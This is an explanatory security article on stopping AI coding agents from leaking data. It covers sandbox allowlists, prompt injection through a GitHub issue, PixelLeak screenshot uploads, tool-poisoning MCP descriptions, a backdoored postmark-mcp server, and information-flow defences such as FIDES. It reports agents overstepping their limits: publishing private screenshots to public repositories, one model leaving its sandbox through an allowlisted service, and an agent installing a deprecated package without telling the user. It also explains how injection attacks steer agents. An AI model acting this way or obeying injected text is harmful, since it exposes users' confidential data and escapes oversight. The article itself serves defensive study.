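Before each run, probes checked that the restrictions worked. Some attempted a forbidden operation directly, while others tried to get around the rules through nested shells, raw IP addresses, unusual ports and child processes. A third group checked that permitted operations still succeeded, to catch sandboxes in which nothing worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started another. Companies could copy this practice with little effort, and broken firewall rules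 otherwise tend to go unnoticed until they are needed.

The table shows how differently five of the models performed behind the allowlist. The last two columns give the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks.

| Model | Success, open | Success, ordinary user | Success, strictest | Cost, open | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
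| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |

All 12 models completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy than with no restrictions. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little.

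The unweighted average success rate across the 12 models was about 74% at the open level, 61% at the middle level and 59% at the strictest. Most of the loss came from removing the administrator account. The network allowlist, read-only directories and further privilege limits together lowered the average by only about two more points, and four models did slightly better at the strictest level than at the middle one, probably by chance. This last step had a clearer effect on cost. One pass by all 12 models cost $993 at the open level, $1,123 at the middle level and $1,325 at the strictest, though a few expensive models dominate those totals.

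This suggests, but does not prove, that an allowlist of common developer sites causes few tasks to fail. The study never restricted only the network, so some tasks that the allowlist would have blocked may already have failed for lack of administrator rights. The same list could therefore cause more failures if a company introduced it before restricting those rights.

Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to protected system locations, and the seventh asked for the number of tokens in a data set that only Hugging Face served. Agents still passed the seventh task in 13 runs because the benchmark checked only the number and they submitted the exact answer, which they had perhaps memorised in training.

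On the other 82 tasks, the success rate fell from 72.5% at the open level to 66.9% for ordinary users and 65.1% under the strictest policy. The agents rarely gave up early, but more runs ran out of time (16.4%, up from 12.0%) or finished with a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%).

To find out what raised costs, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 transcripts. The median cost per run roughly tripled on both tasks compared with the open level. Nearly all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data. The workarounds worked when the task was to compile a C compiler, and the success rate stayed at 84%. On the other task, which needed a machine-learning library and a public image collection, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

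The network rules also produced by far the most refusals. Among the 2,051 runs at the strictest level with complete records, 500 hit the network limit, 283 a privilege limit and 158 a file limit. Runs that hit the network limit did so an average of 10.5 times, and one hit it 171 times. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already refused. Package installers retry automatically, so a burst of refusals in a company's logs is weak evidence of an attack.

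The researchers didn't tell the agents about the policy, so an agent saw only ordinary errors, such as a 403 or a read-only file system, and had to work out the cause. Claude Code includes the name of the refused host in the command's output, which should save some pointless retries, although the study did not test this.

Companies can estimate how much an allowlist will reduce an agent's success rate before they deploy the agent. On the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked under the strictest policy, the success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could therefore run its existing build and test scripts in the sandbox first, and expect the agent to fail more often on tasks where those scripts break.

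The study measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions. It included no attacks on the agents, so it does not estimate how many leaks the allowlist would have prevented.

### What Claude Code and Codex ship with

On a developer's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026. When the developer turns it on, the allowlist starts empty. In the ordinary interactive mode, a command that needs a new host waits while Claude Code asks the developer, who can permit the host for that session or permanently. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews the hosts a command needs. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the proxy allows connections to unlisted hosts unless someone has locked the list.

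Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox even when the sandbox is turned on. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after approval. Administrators can prevent both behaviors and lock the allowlist, with a separate setting for each.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, so the domain list applies to neither. The harness can also have flaws, and Rashidi lists one, since patched, that let a malicious code repository extract data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed that they trusted the repository.

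Developers can put all of Claude Code inside a container or another sandbox with its own allowlist. That list must include the model provider's address and, for users who sign in with an account, Anthropic's login sites. Data can still leave in prompts, as it can with any agent that uses a remote model.

Codex has the safer default. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, commands on a developer's machine have no network access by default, and Codex asks before running one that needs it. But network access and the domain proxy have separate switches, so a developer who turns on only network access gets unrestricted outbound access. With both on, the domain allowlist starts empty, as in Claude Code.

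In Codex's cloud version, a setup script runs with internet access and installs what the project needs. Codex then removes any secrets configured for the environment, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. This works well when the team knows its dependencies in advance, but an agent that needs another library halfway through is stuck or has to build a substitute.

Users who enable internet access can choose a preset list of common package sources, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. They can also limit requests to methods that normally only read data, such as GET. This limit blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still send data out in its URL.

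Claude Code's cloud sessions start with a default allowlist, under a network access setting that Anthropic labels "Trusted". GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also starts with a firewall and a recommended allowlist for downloading dependencies. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, where developers review its changes. Someone who knows the project can then judge whether the agent had a reason to contact that host.

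For confidential code, Codex's offline default is better than a preset allowlist or a sandbox that developers must remember to turn on. But developers may approve frequent requests without reading them, so a short allowlist of package sources that the team has agreed on may protect data better than asking them to approve each host.

### Whose account receives the data

A domain allowlist can't filter by account owner. The company's private repository and a stranger's public one are both on github.com, and a proxy can't distinguish between them without decrypting the traffic.

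Anthropic warns that permitting broad domains such as github.com can create paths for exfiltration, but a developer's allowlist is hard to write without them. The 205-domain list in *Permission Denied* includes github.com and every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers store their own files. The policy blocked huggingface.co, but when the researchers wrote solutions that complied with it, they used Amazon storage and copies on GitHub to get model files that Hugging Face usually serves. Data can also leave through these providers, since anyone can open an account with them.

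Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox, claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The company's current documentation calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary", which is more accurate for any allowlist that contains a public hosting service.

Some sandboxes also restrict which programs can reach each allowed destination. In NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, each rule pairs a set of destinations with a set of programs, and the proxy identifies the calling program before connecting. A company could let only its package installer reach PyPI, so an unknown script could not. This reduces the number of programs that can send data to a host, but a permitted program can still send data to the wrong account on that host.

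An allowlist also protects data only if the permitted servers do not pass it on, a condition that failed in EchoLeak. In October 2026, the security firm AIR reported a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data reach an unapproved server through an approved one, and Vercel had not yet found a patch, according to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under internal testing left its sandbox through an allowlisted service and reached Hugging Face's production systems, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026).

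A company can replace the public package sites with an internal mirror, which blocks access to strangers' accounts on those sites. But a mirror that fetches packages on demand has its own internet connection, so its operators need to patch it promptly and restrict where it can connect.

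## GitHub: leaks through a service the agent may use

A company whose developers store and review their code on GitHub can't replace it with an internal mirror, as it can the public package sites. An agent that helps those developers has to read and write on GitHub, including in private repositories (project folders that only chosen people can open). Agents have leaked data this way. In May 2025, researchers planted instructions that led an agent to publish private files. In September 2026, a security firm reported that agents at about 300 organisations had published internal screenshots without an attacker's involvement.

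### An issue that anyone can write

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the planted instructions. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a test GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had a public repository for a small game and several private repositories containing personal information. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained a prompt injection.

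When the account's owner asked the agent to look through the open issues, the agent read the injected text and fetched data from the private repositories. It then put the data into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The pull request named a private project and revealed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The MCP server used the owner's account as designed, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the demonstration did not rely on a bug. The mistake was to assume that an agent with the owner's access would use it only for the owner's purposes. Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies the attack as an example of the lethal trifecta, with one server supplying all three parts.

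Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the leak. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop checking the calls. It also says many injection detectors miss this attack, but it gives no test results for them and sells a competing product.

### Screenshots for reviewers

*PixelLeak*, published by the endpoint security firm Glow on 29 September 2026, describes leaks that began with routine requests. A developer asked a coding agent to change how a page looked and to show reviewers screenshots from before and after. People could attach images to a pull request in the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, and GitHub's command-line program, gh, had no such feature. Many agents therefore created a public repository and put the screenshots there. Some had first tried a private repository in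 the developer's personal account, which the reviewers couldn't open, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026).

Glow reproduced this behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model on a private Minesweeper project. The agent created "a new public repo" because, by its account, GitHub fetches the images in a pull request anonymously, so reviewers would see broken images if the files stayed in a private repository. It was also trying to keep everything except the game's one page out of the private repository.

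Its reasoning was at least incomplete, because Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an extension for gh, stores images in the private repository, where reviewers with access can see them if signed in to GitHub in their browser.

Some of the published images were sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent published screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial services firm showed its treasury console, including a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill (instructions that agents reuse on later tasks) within a week of first using it. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months before release.

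Glow counted more than 13,000 images in over 900 repositories, published by developers at over 300 organisations (343, according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*). Mynavi News notes that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders copied any. About a third of the organisations had developers using gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes review screenshots under a standard tag. The tag makes the images easy to find, so gitshot users may be overrepresented in Glow's results. Glow also gives no figure for how many agents handled the same kind of request safely, so a company can't use the count to estimate how likely its own agents are to leak.

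The manufacturer's security team missed the leak because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and published the images outside the company's GitHub organisation. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. Glow therefore advises companies to check the accounts of everyone who contributes to their private repositories, including former employees. They should also look at releases and gists (small shared files), because images attached to a release do not appear in the repository's file listing. Scanners that read only text miss data in a screenshot, which limits how much ordinary DLP software can help.

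GitHub had already added the missing feature by the time Glow published its report. Since version 2.99.0, released on 1 September, gh can attach an image directly to a pull request, and GitHub (2026) said coding agents could use this too. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reported that the feature was still missing for private repositories, but GitHub's announcement contradicts this. The update removes the reason for the workaround, but companies still have to install it and delete any saved skill that tells agents to use a public repository. The first release also did not support GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines.

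### Why a domain allowlist passes both leaks

A domain allowlist would have allowed both leaks because the developers needed GitHub for their work. The accounts were valid too. In Invariant's demonstration, the same account owned the private and public repositories. In most PixelLeak cases, the agent published under the username of a developer who was allowed to create public repositories. The proxy checks the destination and GitHub checks the account's permissions, but neither checks whether the content is appropriate for the audience that will see it.

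The same mistake can happen on any site where an agent can publish. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an agent that could apparently read a security firm's internal threat reports. It published an analysis based on them on ClawdINT, a public site Olejnik runs for assessments by AI agents. The agent correctly named its source but published the material anyway.

### Narrower tokens, tools and sessions

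The simplest restriction is to give the agent less access. Software that acts on GitHub presents a token, a string that proves which account it represents and what it may do. A commenter in the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub's fine-grained tokens can be limited to a single repository. If Invariant's agent had used a token for only the public game's repository, it could still have followed the injected instructions, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private files.

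In PixelLeak, the agent needed access to a private repository but didn't need to create new ones, so a token that allowed only the former would have blocked the workaround. This works only if the agent has no other login available. On a developer's laptop, gh often holds the developer's own token, which has much wider permissions, and an agent whose narrow token fails may use that one instead. The sandbox should keep the developer's other tokens out of the agent's reach.

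Narrow tokens can also keep agents from using GitHub's own fix. GitHub's September announcement of image attachments in gh listed the token from an ordinary login and the older "classic" tokens as supported, but not fine-grained ones. A company that followed the advice to use narrow tokens might therefore have found that its agents still couldn't attach screenshots. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists a change on 23 October 2026 after which GitHub's server determines which app installation tokens may attach files, so companies should test their own tokens instead of relying on the September list.

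An MCP server can also restrict an agent to read-only tools. Invariant's agent could then have fetched the private files but could not have opened the pull request. Read-only tools suit an agent that answers questions about code, but a coding agent usually has to submit its work. Data could also still leak by other routes if the agent can fetch web pages or run commands.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting each session to one repository. Its rule compares the repository and owner named in successive tool calls and raises a violation if they differ. After the agent had read issues in the public repository, the rule would have blocked its request for a private one. The rule works without detecting the injection or identifying which repository is private.

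That makes the rule easy to apply, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans repositories, such as updating a shared library and the application that uses it. It might not have prevented PixelLeak either, because a policy on MCP tool calls doesn't cover a gh command that the agent runs in a shell, and the agents were working around gh's limits.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports Glow's advice that security teams configure agents not to work unattended. An approval step can catch an unusual action, such as creating a repository for a minor design change. But the approval request must clearly show that the repository will be public, because a developer who sees only a long command about screenshots may approve it without noticing.

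### Restricting accounts at the proxy

A company whose proxy decrypts traffic can also restrict which GitHub accounts work on its network. The proxy adds the header `sec-GitHub-allowed-enterprise`, with the company's identifier, to each request. If someone uses an account from outside the company, GitHub returns a 403 error and records the refusal in the company's audit log.

The restriction covers the GitHub website, its programming interfaces and Git over HTTPS. It also applies to access tokens, so a program can't avoid it by skipping the login page. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) announced the feature in September. The following month, GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) announced an increase in the limit from one company identifier to 20, which helps groups that run several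 GitHub enterprises.

Checking who owns the account would have blocked PixelLeak uploads to outside personal accounts, if the developer's traffic went through the proxy. It would not by itself have stopped Invariant's leak, because the same permitted account can use both repositories.

The header requires the company to use Enterprise Managed Users, which gives it control of its employees' GitHub accounts. The company's proxy must also decrypt and edit traffic, which has the usual drawbacks of TLS inspection. GitHub lists services that the header does not cover, and companies that want to keep personal accounts out must block SSH connections and Codespaces (GitHub's online development environments) separately. Jobs on GitHub-hosted machines don't pass through the company's proxy unless the company sets up private networking for them. The restriction also doesn't apply to a laptop that connects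 from home without the proxy.

Some employees need a personal account to contribute to open-source projects. GitHub suggests giving them a separate network or excluding their devices from the header. Coding agents should stay on the restricted network even when their users are exempt. Otherwise, the agents with the fewest limits would belong to the developers most accustomed to publishing code.

Judging by how these controls work, they would have affected the two leaks as follows.

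| Control | Invariant's demonstration | PixelLeak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limited to one repository | Blocks access to the private files | Blocks the new repository if the agent has no other login | A separate token for each project |
| Read-only tools | Block the public pull request | Block the upload if the agent also has no write access in its shell | The agent can't submit code |
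| One repository per session | Blocks the move to a private repository | Works only if it also covers shell commands | No work across repositories |
| Account restriction at the proxy | Does not distinguish the repositories | Blocks outside personal accounts on the company network | Managed accounts and TLS inspection |

A company that can adopt only one of these should usually choose the token. It needs no new network equipment, and GitHub enforces its limits wherever the agent runs.

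### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control adds the missing check on whether the audience may see the content. The harness labels each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before a tool sends the data anywhere. In the version most useful here, the label lists the people allowed to read the data.

Suppose the online shop's agent is fixing a page in a private billing repository that Ana, Ben and Chen can read. The harness labels the billing files with those names. The agent also reads a customer's support ticket, which Ben, Chen and Dana can read, and takes a screenshot of the fixed page showing the customer's details. The screenshot contains information from both sources, so only Ben and Chen, who can read both, may see it.

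If S(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, and z comes from x and y, then

S(z) = S(x) ∩ S(y).

The harness allows a write only if R ⊆ S(z), where R is the set of everyone who can read the destination. If the agent tries to upload the screenshot to a public repository, R includes everyone, so the harness blocks the upload. The agent's reason for publishing doesn't affect the decision, because ordinary code compares R with S(z) after the model has produced the tool call.

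The harness would also refuse to attach the screenshot to the pull request in the billing repository, because Ana can read that pull request but not the support ticket. A colleague would probably see no harm in showing her the page, but the labels don't indicate whether sharing it would be harmful.

A second kind of label records whether data is trusted. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of label in two basic rules. The integrity rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data has not influenced the decision or its details. The confidentiality rule permits data to leave only if everyone at the destination is allowed to read it.

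Either rule would have stopped Invariant's leak. The integrity rule would have refused the pull request because the issue came from a stranger, and the confidentiality rule would have refused it because the private files' labels excluded the public. Only the confidentiality rule reliably covers PixelLeak, because the integrity rule could have allowed an upload that involved no stranger's instructions.

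This matters because some designs relax the confidentiality rule. In the experiments in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool that sends data out may run if it satisfies either rule, because a disclosure decided without untrusted influence was presumably intentional. That is reasonable if the only concern is prompt injection, but in PixelLeak the agents chose to publish the screenshots without being asked to by their users. A company that also wants to prevent accidents should apply the confidentiality rule to every outgoing write.

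### CaMeL and FIDES

Labels spread quickly once a language model is involved. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the model's input influenced its output, so the safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. For example, after an agent opens one email from a stranger, all its later actions count as untrusted.

CaMeL (Google DeepMind and academic researchers, 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) address this with an idea Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, chooses the tool calls but doesn't see untrusted content. The harness stores that content in variables and shows the planner only their names. If an email needs summarising, a second model with no tools reads it. The planner can then pass the summary to a messaging tool without reading it.

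Kolluri and colleagues explain that in CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. An email with injected instructions therefore can't add a step to the plan. But if a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the plan has to depend on what the email says.

FIDES is more flexible. It hides a result only if the result's label is stricter than the conversation's current label. The planner can open a variable, but doing so tightens the conversation's label. The design also allows the second model to return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. An outsider can still influence a yes-or-no answer, but can't fit a set of instructions into it.

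The guarantee covers direct flows of labelled data if the labels, the policy, the planner's model and the tools are sound. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about private data. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private. The second model can also produce a false or empty summary if an email contains instructions to do so.

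The researchers tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and the attacks are injections in the data the agent's tools return. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple.

With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with its policy checks turned off allowed 21, and a defence that removed unneeded tools before each task allowed 20. With the checks on, neither FIDES nor an ordinary agent allowed any, so FIDES's variables mainly helped the agent finish more of its work.

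These counts exclude cases that the researchers believed the benchmark had scored wrongly. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks on the full system, including harmless actions that the policy permitted. "None" therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but injected text could still have some effect.

The price in completed tasks was high, as the results without attacks show.

| GPT-4o agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
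|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks on average across the four environments, and the full version of FIDES completed about 50%. Most of that drop came from using variables, which lowered the average to about 61% even without policy checks, partly because GPT-4o confused the variables' names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Today's models are stronger still and would probably lose fewer tasks this way.

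A better model can't recover all the losses. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The integrity rule can't distinguish this from obeying an injection, because in both cases text from an untrusted file determines what happens to the money.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, estimate that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES lose up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. The drop is larger in the GPT-4o results, so this estimate presumably reflects other models or another way of averaging. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent that gets no human help against an unprotected one that may do anything, whereas many real products ask a person before each consequential action.

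They therefore counted how many approvals an agent would need if it asked only when a policy check failed. Basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. Their new agent, Prudentia, which knows the labels and policies and plans around them, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9. Without any approvals, it also completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a second benchmark whose tasks never require the planner to read untrusted data. The researchers assumed a person would approve every call in a successful run, so the study measures how often people would be interrupted but not how well they would decide.

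Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a hasty endorsement can do more harm than a hasty approval of one action, because any instructions hidden in the email are trusted from then on.

*SPA* (2026) extends label tracking to agents that keep data between requests. Without this extension, an agent could save a private file's contents during one request and publish them during a later one, after the label was lost. SPA keeps labels attached to saved results and produces a complete plan before any tool runs. Its test set, AgentDojo-MQ, includes attacks whose effects appear only in a later request. A rule of one repository per session would still allow such delayed leaks if the agent could carry notes between sessions.

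### Who assigns the labels

The guarantee depends on accurate labels. In FIDES, small programs around the tools label data as the agent reads it. For an email, they can take the permitted readers from the sender and recipient fields. For a GitHub repository, they could use the list of people with access, so administrators wouldn't have to label every file.

Trust labels were easier to get right in the benchmark than they would be in a company. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. A company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to decide, for example, whether to trust an issue written by a contractor, or an employee's issue that quotes a customer.

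Screenshots taken by coding agents are harder to label than emails. The agent starts the application with a shell command, the application loads records from a database, and another program saves the screenshot. A harness that receives only the command can't determine which records appear in the screenshot. It is safest to treat everything produced in a workspace with private files as private, even a screenshot of an empty page.

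With labels this broad, most of what a company's agents produce is soon labeled private, and detailed lists of readers shrink until hardly anyone may see the results. Hiding data in variables slows this down. Costa and colleagues also mention research on finding which inputs influenced a model's answer and regenerating the answer from those alone, which can justify a looser label. FIDES did not use that method.

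Eventually, someone has to declassify data, which means allowing more people to read it than its label permits. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues made Prudentia request approval for each tool call rather than for declassifying a whole piece of data. This works better for screenshots, since a developer may be happy to show one to a supplier but not to everyone on GitHub.

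For coding agents, a company could avoid many of these requests by starting with two labels, internal and public. Everything from a private repository, internal application or company database would be internal, and the harness would check the label only when an agent writes somewhere outsiders can read. Ana could then see the screenshot in the billing repository, because that write stays inside the company. The two labels would not protect a support ticket from curious colleagues, but they would cover the uploads in PixelLeak with far fewer refusals. To enforce them, the company would have to route every GitHub write through a tool that checks labels, and keep GitHub tokens out of the agent's shell. A developer releasing internal code as open source would approve that release explicitly.

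## Malicious and abandoned MCP servers

A label check happens before a tool call runs, so it works only if the tool then does exactly what the call says. An MCP server called postmark-mcp sent email through Postmark, a service that companies use for automated messages such as invoices and password resets. In September 2025, after an update, it also sent a copy of every message to its developer.

### The update to postmark-mcp

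A developer took the code of Postmark's real MCP server from GitHub and published it under the same name on the package registry npm. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which put the developer's address in the BCC field of each email, where the other recipients couldn't see it. The security firm Koi discovered the change. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

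The package appears to have become malicious within days, although Koi presented the case as one in which a tool can be legitimate for months first. The developer uploaded the package on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If both dates are right, users had only two days to build trust in the clean versions, and Postmark's name probably attracted more of them than the package's record did. Koi published its findings on 25 September, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reported, and a public database of malicious packages added an entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the next day.

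Nobody has published a count of the victims. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It then assumed that each organisation lost 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives a total of 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Only the downloads were measured, and they include repeat downloads, automated downloads by mirrors and scanners, and some from before the malicious version was released. The number of affected organisations could therefore be far below 300.

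When Koi contacted the developer, he gave no explanation and deleted the package. That stopped new installations but left existing copies running. Updating would not have helped, because ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* lists version 1.0.18 as malware too. Koi advised users to uninstall the server, replace any credentials they had sent by email, and search their mail logs for the hidden recipient.

### Why the agent's network rules missed it

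Suppose the online shop's assistant uses this server to email a customer a password reset link. The model produces a tool call with the customer's address, a subject and the text, and an employee approves it. The harness passes the call to the server, which adds the hidden recipient and sends the request to Postmark. Postmark's machines then deliver both copies.

The agent never connected to the developer's domain, so an allowlist on its connections would have blocked nothing. The tool call looked correct to the employee and the model, and would have looked correct to a gateway in front of the server. An allowlist on the server's own connections would also have failed, because the server contacted only Postmark, which it needed to work.

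The extra recipient first appeared in the request from the MCP server to Postmark. A proxy that decrypted this request could have compared the recipients with those in the approved tool call. A simpler check is to compare Postmark's delivery log with the harness's record of tool calls, although this detects the theft only after the first emails have been sent.

### Tool descriptions that steer the model

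A malicious server can also cause a leak when nobody uses its tools. The model reads the description of every available tool, so an attacker can put instructions in one. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that many harnesses don't show users the full descriptions by default.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated the technique. The researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to their own server, which offered a "fact of the day" tool. The user approved this harmless tool, but the next time the researchers' server started, it presented a different description containing instructions about WhatsApp. The agent then sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers had chosen.

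The attack worked without the fact-of-the-day tool ever running. The data left through WhatsApp, and encryption protected it in transit but did not stop it from reaching the wrong recipient. Invariant notes that isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the model only had to read the server's text for the attack to work.

The demonstration worked because the harness treated approval of a tool as permanent. Some clients showed users a tool's description at the start, but Invariant found that they did not notify users when it changed. The confirmation window was a weak second check because it showed a raw phone number instead of a contact's name and left most of the long message out of view. A better window would wrap the text so that the user could see the whole message before the agent sent it.

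Invariant also got the agent to leak the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained a prompt injection. This took more work than the attack with the poisoned tool description. The researchers suspect that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, partly because of how developers train the models. If that is right, a company should review descriptions at least as strictly as it filters the data that tools return.

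A poisoned description can also stay inactive until the conversation contains something valuable. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which the model forwards the conversation only after a chosen phrase comes up. An attacker could choose a pattern that matches API keys or financial details. A short trial of the server would probably miss the attack, and a single small transfer would not look unusual on the network.

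### MCPhantom: servers without a maintainer

Abandoned servers can be dangerous even without a malicious author, because their flaws go unfixed. In November 2026, Glow, the firm that reported PixelLeak, described how coding agents install such servers on developers' machines, a pattern it calls MCPhantom. In one example from Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, a developer asked an agent to set up a GitHub MCP server. The agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The old server's repository is archived and marked as receiving no more security updates.

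Glow reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions and counted only those in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The 98% figure does not measure how often agents pick a deprecated server, because Glow left out the sessions in which they picked a current one.

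The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other products, with models from three companies, so changing agents is unlikely to solve the problem. Developers and automated systems have downloaded the deprecated packages from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. The old GitHub server alone had 185,239 downloads in one week. These figures can't be converted into a number of machines, for the same reasons as with postmark-mcp, but they show that people kept using the code after it was archived.

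Glow found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the server start any other program in place of the browser, and that program then runs under the permission the developer gave for web browsing. The maintainers closed Glow's report because they had archived the server in May 2025. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated on npm, which warns users but does not prevent installation. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

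Most software inventories miss these servers because of how they start. Agents usually run them with npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step. The package never appears in a project's dependency file, where scanners look for vulnerable components. The flaws also have no CVE numbers for a scanner to match. Monitoring software on the laptop records a trusted program, Node, fetching a public package, which is routine on a developer's machine. An inventory of installed applications omits the server because npx does not register it as one. Glow advises security teams to search the MCP configuration files on each machine instead.

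Telling the agent to check a package before installing it isn't enough. In one session, the agent looked up a package, saw a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Many harnesses support hooks, which are scripts that run before a command and can block it. A hook with a list of deprecated packages would not depend on the model's judgment. Retraining models to forget the old names would be expensive. The owners can't remove the popular packages either, because npm lets them withdraw a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week, it has a single owner, and no public package depends on it.

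### A private registry with pinned versions

Errico and colleagues recommend that companies run a private registry of approved servers and block direct installation from npm, PyPI and public MCP catalogues. Before a server enters the registry, the security team reviews its code and dependencies and scans it for malware and stored secrets. The team then pins the approved version, so users get exactly that version until an update passes the same review.

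The official MCP registry doesn't review the code of the servers it lists. A publisher only has to prove ownership of a GitHub repository or a domain. Server names are also unreliable. Errico and colleagues reported in 2025 that Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI offered two packages with official-sounding names.

A careful reviewer could have rejected postmark-mcp at two points. Postmark had not published its server on npm, so a simple check of the package's origin would have failed. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have shown a single new line containing an outside email address. A patient author could hide such a change better, so review lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

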